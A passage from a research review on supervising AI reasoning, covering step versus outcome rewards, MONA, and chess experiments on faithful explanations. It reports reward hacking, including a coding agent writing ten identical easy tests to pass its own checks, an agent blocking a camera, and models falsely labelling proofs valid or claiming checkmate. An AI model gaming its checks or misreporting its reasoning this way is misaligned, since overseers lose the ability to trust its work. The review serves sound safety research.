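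A reward for correct answers would remove the advantage of the empty sentence. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining step scores with an outcome check, and training reward models on examples designed to fool them. The prover-verifier game does the second by retraining its verifier on convincing wrong solutions.

### Whether teaching a task requires step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions outcomes can be nearly as informative as step labels, even though step labels show the solver where it went wrong. In their model, each step of a solution has a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. An overseer who sees only the sums can estimate the separate rewards by choosing the reward function whose totals best match the observed outcomes.

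The overseer can then use these estimates to predict how well a new solver will do. With high probability, the error in this prediction is at most a constant times

*H*^1.5 × √(*C* × log(*K*/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of graded solutions, *K* is the number of reward functions considered, which must include the true one, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the old solutions cover the new solver's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the new solver takes a step in a given situation to how often the old solver does. If the number of steps doubles, the overseer needs eight times as many graded solutions for the same guarantee. This growth is polynomial, which is much slower than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

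The guarantee is weaker for language models than it looks. A language model's situation at each step normally includes everything it has written so far, so the last step and the situation it is taken in together make up the whole solution. *C* can then be huge unless the new solver behaves much like the old one. This problem also affects standard guarantees for process supervision, so it doesn't give step labels an advantage.

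For tacit competence, the more important assumption is that the step rewards add up to the outcome reward. Both kinds of supervision then reward the same goal and differ only in how much detail they provide. The theorem does not apply to a labeler who rejects a correct step because it lacks an explanation, since that labeler is rewarding a different goal. The theorem does suggest that an overseer who can check results doesn't need human step labels just to teach the task. If step labels work better in practice, Jia and colleagues expect the cause to be a weakness in current training methods.

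A good step reward can also be derived from outcomes. Sampling continuations from before and after a step shows how much the step changes the solver's chance of success. This change, called the advantage, works as an optimal step reward, while using the chance itself can produce a worse solver. Neither reward selects against useful steps merely because people can't follow them.

A model can also learn to judge steps from outcome labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer.

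Fan and colleagues built a training method on this effect. A judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right. It earns reward only if the prediction is correct. After one judge trained on 3,200 solutions, its score for locating the first error rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100, higher than the scores of process reward models trained on step labels.

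Fan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much the judge's written thoughts, *Z*, must reveal about which steps are correct, *Y*. Let *D* be whether the solution is right, and let *S* be what the judge has taken in before it writes anything. Then

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *S*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *S*) − *H*_b(*P*) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *S*)

Here *H* stands for uncertainty in bits, not the number of steps. The left side is the information that the thoughts add about the steps. On the right, the first term is the judge's uncertainty about the solution before it starts writing, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate *P*, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which steps were correct.

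Suppose these terms are 0.9, 0.29 (for an error rate of 5%) and 0.1. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps. But if the judge can nearly tell at a glance whether a solution is right, the first term might be only 0.3, which makes the right side negative, so the formula sets no minimum. A judge with tacit competence can therefore earn full reward even if its written thoughts contain no useful information about the steps.

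In one experiment, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became better at predicting outcomes as it trained, but its step labels improved only briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. Training improved a judge's ability to find errors by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts first, but by only 0.7 points when the same model gave only labels. These experiments trained judges, so they do not show whether solvers trained on outcomes also learn to report their steps accurately.

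### Proofs that a verifier accepts

DeepSeek returned to learned rewards for reasoning in DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing project described earlier. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then labeled them valid. The project's starting model also tended to write short proofs with many errors.

The new model learns to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier scores the proof, and the check for invented faults now also applies to the model's own assessment. As long as the response follows the required format, the reward is

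*R* = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the assessment

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the absolute difference between it and the verifier's score. The table shows the reward when the assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
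| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model earns some reward for reporting that its proof has failed, but none for falsely claiming success. It can earn more by finding and fixing faults before it submits the proof. When the final model failed to solve a competition problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt.

So that the verifier would improve along with the proofs, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, used other runs to check any faults it reported, and trained it on the resulting labels. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

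Checkable proofs and strong competition results improved together under this training, but the reward applies only to the model's final response. Before writing it, the model can reason at length, try ideas that fail and follow hunches without having to justify them to the verifier. The same model reasons privately and earns reward for its proof, a setup that Kim and Lee's comparison did not include. Training can therefore reward tacit skill in finding proofs, whereas grading every step of the private reasoning might penalise that skill.

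### Why mathematics is a favourable domain

Mathematicians accept a result only after somebody has proved it, so a solver rewarded for checkable reasoning has to do little more than success already requires. Solvers can also imitate the many written solutions to school and competition problems, and labelers can use them as a standard for grading.

Wrong steps in mathematics tend to lead to wrong answers, so Uesato and colleagues expect rewards for steps and for outcomes to agree more closely there than in other domains. An assistant rewarded for an outcome such as high satisfaction ratings, for example, might learn to manipulate its users.

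The link was already weaker when Fan and colleagues trained judges on agent tasks, such as searching for information or using software tools. The judges' accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. An agent can fail because it omitted a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, even if no step it took was clearly wrong.

Many other skills produce results that don't need an argument to be complete. A chip layout, for example, can work even if its designer can't defend each decision. Rewarding each stated step would penalise such successes when the reasons were missing, and mathematics offers few chances to observe this effect.

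## Training experiments that reward only what an overseer can foresee

A chip designer may make a decision that she can't defend in words but that an experienced colleague recognises as good. An overseer could reward such decisions directly, without asking for reasons. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) test a training method that works this way, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The model learns from the immediate reward for each action and from an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but never from what actually happens later.

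Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and together they earn a high reward for something the designers did not want. For example, an agent might cover a sensor and then break the rule the sensor was meant to enforce. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the broader aim as keeping an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people.

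### What the two methods optimise

Let *r*ₜ be the reward for the action at step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise this reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps:

*r*ₜ + 𝔼[*γ* *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*² *r*ₜ₊₂ + … ]

Here *γ*, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with the overseer's approval *A*ₜ, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects:

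*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

In ordinary training, an odd first action becomes more common if it happens to lead to high rewards later. Under MONA, those later rewards have no effect on it. The action earns extra approval only if the overseer can see what it is for, and Farquhar and colleagues add that opaque plans will probably have drawbacks of their own. The agent may fully understand such a plan and still have no incentive to carry it out.

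In the following invented example, an agent chooses among three plans. Each starts with an action that earns no immediate reward.

| Plan | Overseer's estimate | Later measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Baffling but excellent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hidden cheat | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the cheat because it has the highest measured reward. Under MONA, both the cheat and the excellent plan lose to the familiar plan, because the overseer sees no special benefit in their first actions. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the cheat as a cheat.

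Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

### Judging the action, with or without an explanation

The overseer in MONA judges the agent's actions. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer rates it, but they don't require it to. They warn that explanations could make it easier for the agent to win approval for a bad action. In their programming experiment, they told the agent not to write any reasoning.

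Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee penalises tacit competence less than grading only explanations does. A model that writes a good program without being able to explain how can still earn full immediate reward when the program runs correctly. The overseer's judgment can also be tacit, since an experienced chess player may sense that a quiet move is strong without being able to say why. But the overseer has to recognise the action's value before seeing its results.

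How much this demands of the overseer depends on the size of a step. The overseer has to judge only the finished program if the whole program is one step, but has to see the point of each line if every line is a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately.

Whether the agent can use skills the overseer lacks also depends on how the overseer estimates an action's usefulness. In the strictest version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. The main experiments used a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues from there. This leaves room for such skills, because judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, but would then have to trust their judgment.

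Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, say that an agent trained this way could still do things people can't, either by working at greater speed and scale or by inventing a new strategy and explaining why it would work. An agent whose tacit skill produces surprising strategies would therefore again have to put its reasons into words.

A commenter on the post suggested applying MONA to written reasoning, treating each step of the trace as an action. Raters would score a leap they could not follow, even a correct one, lower than a series of steps that each made sense. This would be a form of process supervision.

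### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on short Python problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A separate copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The setup stands in for tasks so complex that people must rely on the agent to help define success.

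Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later reward, which gave the model an incentive to write tests that were easy to pass.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training reached the higher measured reward, while MONA did better on held-out tests that the agents had not written.

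By the measure that matters, MONA produced the more capable programmer. But the experiment offered no obvious way to do better with a good but opaque strategy. Looking ahead mainly helped the model by letting it write easy tests, so removing that foresight did little harm. Anyone who read ten identical tests would also have recognized the cheating. The grader accepted them because its instructions did not mention coverage.

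Gemini was also already so good at these problems that training could barely improve it. To create room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, but the agent learned nothing new under MONA. Some of the improvement under MONA may therefore have come from the agent recovering a skill that the prompt had suppressed.

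MONA does nothing to stop cheating within a single step. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. In the final version of the experiment, a length penalty removed the incentive to do this.

### How good the overseer's foresight must be

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver one box. It can earn more by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

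The simulated overseer initially used the exact value of each position to an agent that behaved as intended. The researchers then added random noise to these values. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step (MONA) to the whole 50-step episode (ordinary reinforcement learning).

When the overseer had perfect foresight, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and agents that optimised further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were noisier, the one-step agent was less reliable, and an agent had to optimise further ahead to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find an intermediate horizon that gave strong performance without cheating, but in a real task they would not know that horizon in advance.

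When the overseer gave no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided cheating better than agents with a very noisy overseer. This fits the researchers' view that a short horizon makes the agent safer and approval makes it competent. It also means that learning a skill whose benefits come late depends heavily on an overseer who can recognise it early.

MONA can remove a strategy that an agent already has. In a further test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this habit with the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. An excellent strategy would presumably disappear too if the overseer rated its actions below the alternatives, though nobody tested this.

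Farquhar and colleagues also prove two results about ideal overseers. If the overseer's approval equals the value of the agent's next position under the best possible play, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If approval instead equals what a particular expert would achieve from that position, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can copy the expert's action at every step and chooses a different action only if it is at least as good.

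These results show that an agent trained with this method is not limited to imitating people. But the first result depends on an overseer who already knows the value of every action, including actions whose merits no human has noticed, and the second requires accurate predictions of how well the expert would do in positions the expert might never have chosen to enter.

### Move 37 and the strategies that MONA gives up

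MONA's designers cite a move from the board game Go as an example of the excellent strategies that the method gives up. The program AlphaGo played it in March 2016, as move 37 of the second game in a match it won against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. According to Google DeepMind's online history *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used.

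AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It then played against itself and trained to win rather than to predict moves (Silver, 2016). If the reward had instead been expert players' approval, they would probably have judged move 37 a mistake, and training would have made such moves rarer. Farquhar and colleagues think the move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

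AlphaGo could not explain the move, but players could study it afterwards and learn from it. Overseers who had done so might approve of similar moves in future. However, an agent trained only on their earlier judgments would have been unlikely to make the original move.

People can sometimes foresee a surprising move. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally improbable, and it helped him win. An overseer who relied on what people usually play might reject both moves, while one with time to study the positions might accept at least Lee's.

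Move 37 was worth learning because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measured reward is only a rough guide to what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the measure. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often a high score reflects what people want.

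For the invented plans above, whether ordinary training does better than MONA depends on how often it settles on the hidden cheat and how much harm the cheat does. Suppose ordinary training settles on the cheat with probability *h* and on the excellent plan otherwise. Its average true value is then 0.9 − 1.9*h*, compared with 0.6 for the familiar plan under MONA, so ordinary training is better as long as *h* is below about 16%. If the cheat does ten times as much harm, with a true value of −10, the limit falls to about 3%.

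Early in 2025, MONA's designers recommended against using it on existing systems, because the harm from reward hacking was still limited and developers could usually detect and correct it. They proposed MONA for much more capable systems with vague criteria for success, and for special cases where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

Liang, Hu and colleagues doubt that overseers should rely on foresight. They argue in *RLHS* (2025) that an AI system's output can distort people's predictions of its consequences. Their method asks people for feedback after they see a simulated outcome, and they show theoretically that this generally reduces misalignment. Such feedback could reward a good move that nobody had foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues reply that it addresses single-step problems, such as telling users what they want to hear, but again allows multi-step hacking, in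 which an agent could earn reward for arranging an outcome that merely looked good.

### Measuring the cost

*Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a 2025 blog post, rules out MONA mainly "for capabilities reasons". Measured reward can't show how much capability is lost under MONA, because successful cheating raises the reward too. MONA will almost always get a lower measured reward than ordinary training, which optimises total reward directly. Researchers need a separate measure of true performance, like the held-out tests in the programming experiment.

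*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a limited follow-up. In the original project's published data, agents under ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With a perfect overseer, MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple models that learned from examples to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating. The best reported agent trained with a learned overseer also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

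The agent failed at a simple task that the designers understood completely, and the grid contains no cleverer strategy that it could have missed, so this drop of 88 percentage points does not measure what an agent loses by giving up opaque strategies. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might have brought back competence, cheating or both. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result does show that approval from a weak overseer can look safe simply because the agent has learned very little.

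In the online discussion of *MONA*, one of its designers agreed that the method needs testing on tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to cheat at. The team had tried more realistic settings, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models, and the core members have since moved on to other projects. Measuring directly how much performance the method loses would require a task where the overseer can't understand the best strategies but researchers can still tell good results from bad. Go and chess meet both conditions, but neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath trained an agent on them.

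## Training experiments in chess, where skill is hard to put into words

Chess allows the kind of test that MONA still lacks. A chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can rate a move without relying on the explanation given for it. Researchers can also use the engine and the rules of chess to check many of the claims in an explanation, such as whether a move takes a bishop or which side has the better position. They can therefore measure skill and explanation separately, which is hard in mathematics, where a written argument is usually part of the result.

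### A strong player that uses no words

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network that plays chess without writing anything. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one.

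Stockfish gets its estimates by searching through possible continuations, whereas the network does no explicit search. It still reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings among people and among programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves were overwhelmingly winning, the network could switch back and forth between plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among them.

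The network's only output is a rating for each move, so its competence is entirely tacit, though someone else might be able to put the skill into words. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a grandmaster-level chess transformer of the same size. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

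### Rewarding good moves and true claims

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* uses the network from Ruoss and colleagues to grade language models that must explain their moves. The main experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers first fine-tuned each on 10,000 analyses that a program had assembled from Stockfish's evaluations.

All these analyses follow the same pattern. Each covers three candidate moves and includes, for each move, whether it captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, a prediction of how play would continue, and an evaluation in pawns and as a percentage chance of winning. The analysis ends with the move that has the highest chance. Because the pattern is fixed, a simple program can find and check every claim.

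The models then trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles. For each response, the reward was

*R* = *F* + *Q* + *λ* × (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₇*r*₇)

Here *F* rewards the right format, and *Q* is the wordless network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each *r* is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, the weights *w* add up to 1, and the researchers set *λ* to 1.

Six of the scores cover captures, checks, forced mates, the evaluation in pawns, the chance of winning and the predicted continuation. A stated chance of winning gets full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's and none if it is off by more than 10, so an error of 5 points earns about half. A missing claim earns nothing. The seventh score is for consistency, meaning that the model plays the candidate move it gave the highest chance of winning.

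The weights shift during training towards the claims that the model finds hardest. Before a minimum applies, each weight is proportional to

exp((1 − *μ*) / *T*)

where *μ* is a running average of the model's recent scores for that kind of claim and *T* controls how sharply the weights differ. Recognising checks soon became easy, and its weight fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05. Predicting continuations stayed hard, and its weight rose to 0.24. The shifting weights helped most when a model started with more chess knowledge. After fine-tuning on a million analyses, they reduced the average error in the stated chance of winning from 22.0 to 18.7 percentage points, compared with fixed weights.

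### When only the move earned reward

For comparison, the researchers trained the same fine-tuned models without the reward for claims. In the table, accuracy is the share of test positions in which the model found the single best move from an average of 27 legal moves. The last column gives the average error in the stated chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Consistency | Error in chance of winning |
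|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.961 | 0.310 |
| Then reward for moves | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.452 |
| Or reward for moves and claims | 0.536 | 0.978 | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 0.215 | 0.978 | 0.346 |
| Then reward for moves | 0.541 | 0.312 | 0.732 |
| Or reward for moves and claims | 0.545 | 0.985 | 0.286 |

Rewarding only the moves more than doubled accuracy but made the analysis worse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's consistency fell to 0.312, which the researchers take to mean that nearly 70% of its moves contradicted its stated evaluation.

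Some of these failures were probably omissions rather than contradictions. The scoring gives a missing or degenerate analysis the worst possible mark, and the researchers observed that models trained this way often left out the chances of winning or gave almost the same one for every move. The clearest case is the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose consistency fell to 0 and error rose to 1.0, the scores for never stating a chance of winning. It still named candidate moves, predicted continuations, and found the best move 54.6% of the time.

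Other analyses contained invented claims. In one position, a model generated nearly identical analyses for two different moves, both with the false claim that the move forced checkmate in ten.

The models therefore played better while their written analysis got worse. The reward did not depend on the analysis, so updates that improved the moves could overwrite what fine-tuning had taught the models about it. But training on results does not always make false claims more common. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that in a chess model that reasons in internal states instead of words, reinforcement learning left accuracy on a plateau but made illegal moves rarer and ended false claims of checkmate.

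When researchers trained Qwen3-4B for good moves without first teaching it the fixed pattern, longer analyses went with worse play. The model was right more than 80% of the time when it wrote fewer than 256 tokens, but less than 30% of the time when it wrote more than 1,024. Hard positions may lead to longer analyses, so this doesn't show that writing more made the model play worse. But its success with short analyses is what one would expect if it recognised many of the moves without working them out in writing.

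### What the reward for claims added

With the full reward, both 8-billion-parameter models played as well as those rewarded only for moves, and their analyses were much more accurate. The differences in move accuracy, 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, are too small to count as improvements. Smaller models showed the same pattern. With the full reward, Qwen3-4B found the best move 54.4% of the time and had a consistency of 0.968, compared with 54.6% and 0 when it was rewarded only for moves. Rewarding true claims did not measurably reduce accuracy, unlike the prover-verifier game's reward for convincing solutions.

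The moves also came to depend more on the written analysis. In one test, the researchers altered the stated chances of winning so that the candidates ranked in a different order. This changed the final move in 93.6% of positions for models trained with the full reward and 41.5% for those rewarded for moves alone. In another test, they replaced the move named in the conclusion, which changed the final move in 83.6% of positions with the full reward and 57.8% with the move-only reward.

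These tests show that the model uses its written ratings to choose a move, but not how it arrives at those ratings. If the model writes that a rook move wins 87% of the time, the number may come from the same kind of unexplained judgment that the wordless network uses. The predicted continuation gives some support for the number, but predicted continuations were the kind of claim the models learned least well. Training may therefore have taught the models to report judgments they make tacitly without teaching them to explain those judgments.

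An overseer can still use such a report to compare the model's stated evaluation with Stockfish's and to see which alternatives the model considered. Qwen3-8B analysed about three moves per position when trained with the full reward, compared with 1.6 when the reward depended only on the move. But a club player who reads that a quiet move wins 87% of the time may still not know why.

### Who did the grading

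In all these experiments, a network that already played very well graded the model's moves, and the model earned reward for good ones. An overseer who couldn't tell good moves from bad couldn't provide that reward. The checks on the analysis also relied on Stockfish, so true claims earned reward whether or not a person could have followed or verified them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about rewarding true statements, but very little about rewarding explanations that people find convincing.

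The researchers never trained a chess model on the reasoning reward alone, which would have been the closest test of what happens when only stated reasoning counts. Even that reward would have covered much of what good play requires, since a model that rates its candidate moves accurately and plays the highest-rated one will play well if the candidates include good moves. But the consistency score doesn't depend on whether the candidates are good, so a model might also earn a high reward by analysing weak moves accurately.

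One extra run came closer to rewarding what a reader likes. The researchers kept the reward for good moves but replaced the checks on claims with scores from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The trained model wrote informal analyses that sounded like someone thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that the grader scored this style as if it were careful thought.

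Two other language models rated these analyses well below those from models whose claims were checked during training. One gave them an average of 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4. The researchers did not report how often the model that wrote them found the best move, so we can't tell whether training it to please a reader made it play worse.

The models were also weak players when training began, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a model that already played well but couldn't explain its moves. The researchers did not test whether the trained models could still find good moves when asked to answer immediately, without analysis. The models' skill could have shifted from quick recognition to written comparison, or the reverse, with no change in accuracy.

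### The same pattern in school mathematics

The researchers repeated the comparison on the GSM8K word problems with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. They checked whether the arithmetic in each written step was correct and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
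| Then reward for answers | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Or reward for answers and reasoning | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The model rewarded only for answers got 76% of the problems right, although about a third of its written calculations were wrong. On more than a third of the problems, its answer did not match the conclusion of its written reasoning. Some of its correct answers must therefore have come from something other than that reasoning, so even in school mathematics, a small model's skill can become partly separate from the steps it writes.

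The researchers also found that checking the steps did not lower accuracy in a version of the model without prior training in written reasoning. Its accuracy was about 72% whether or not the reward counted correct calculations, but the share of calculations that were correct rose from 61.8% to 97.4% when it did.

They also tried rewarding only one aspect of the reasoning. The model solved 75.3% of problems when rewarded for its arithmetic and 75.2% when rewarded for reasoning that matched its answer. These results could be valuable evidence about rewarding reasoning alone, but the researchers don't say whether they kept the reward for correct answers. If they did, the results show only that one kind of check does almost as well as two.

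### What the model learned beforehand

Rewarding only results doesn't always make a model's stated reasoning diverge from its skill. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares chess models that had learned from different material before receiving the same kind of reward for correct answers. One learned from positions paired with only the best move. Another learned from lines of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, followed by the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. A third learned from the single moves and then the lines, which gave it twice as much fine-tuning.

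In the table, move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. Another language model scored the reasoning out of 10, partly for whether the move agreed with the analysis. The paper calls this agreement "faithfulness", but the analysis may not have produced the move even when the two agree.

| Learned from | Move quality after reinforcement learning | Reasoning score before and after |
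|---|---|---|
| Mostly single best moves | 0.82 | 5.0, then 2.2 |
| Mostly lines of play | 0.75 | 4.9, then 5.1 |
| Single moves, then lines | 0.83 | 5.1, then 4.8 |

The model that discussed a king move to f2 and then played b2 to b3 had learned mainly from single best moves. Its play improved greatly under reinforcement learning while its analysis became disconnected from its moves. The researchers suggest that it combined "strong latent capability" with a weak ability to reason in words, and may have been justifying moves it had already chosen. A model trained to follow lines of play may be better able to use written analysis, because it has already learned how one move leads to the next.

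The third model played as well as the first and kept most of its reasoning score, so strong play did not require the stated reasoning to diverge from the moves. However, the third model had more training, and the experiments used only one base model. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of two human experts.

Training on written explanations of the search worked less well than training on moves alone. In smaller tests with equal amounts of text, the researchers trained one model on explanations that a program had written from Stockfish's search, and another on only the best moves. After reinforcement learning, move quality was 0.53 for the model trained on explanations and 0.71 for the one trained on moves. Much of the explanatory text was stock phrases with little information about chess. Better explanations might teach more, so the result doesn't show that words can't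 convey the skill.

### Teaching a network's ideas to grandmasters

Another approach is to leave a strong chess network unchanged and train a separate model to describe what the network has learned. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connect a language model to a chess network that doesn't use language, and train the language model to answer questions about what the network represents. The language model then analyses the positions that its best candidate moves would lead to, combines these analyses into an explanation of the current position, and trains on the result. Other language models rated the explanations as fluent and nearly as coherent as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a coherent explanation may not describe why the network rates one move above another.

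The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. This suggests that people might already have concepts for much of a skill learned without words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them.

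They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero searches through possible lines of play before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. Let *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ be the network's activity at step *t* of a preferred and a rejected line. They then found the simplest direction along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

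minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and minimising it makes most of the entries zero. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid. To find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training, they concentrated on positions where two late versions of it chose different moves.

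Many of the resulting directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. They chose a student that agreed with its teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty test then eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. To pass, a concept had to be described better by patterns in AlphaZero's games than by patterns in human games.

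The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
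| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster placed a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, but solved two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

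Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It included only four grandmasters, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this is less likely in players who already search for unusual ideas, but they can't rule it out.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without a verbal explanation. The researchers later wrote descriptions of some concepts, but warned that these might be incomplete and that a new concept might need a new word. Tacit skill can therefore be taught before anyone can put it into words, much as a chess coach teaches a theme through a series of puzzles. We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn this way, because the researchers selected concepts that another network could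 learn quickly and taught them to some of the best players in the world.

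## Measurements of readability and performance in reasoning models

The training experiments so far mostly used small models, with rewards that researchers designed for the experiments. Leading reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct results, so if skill and readable reasoning compete, their traces should have become harder to read as the models improved. Researchers have looked for signs of this in finished models, and have also tested whether small models learn more from traces that people can follow.

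### Teaching small models with different traces

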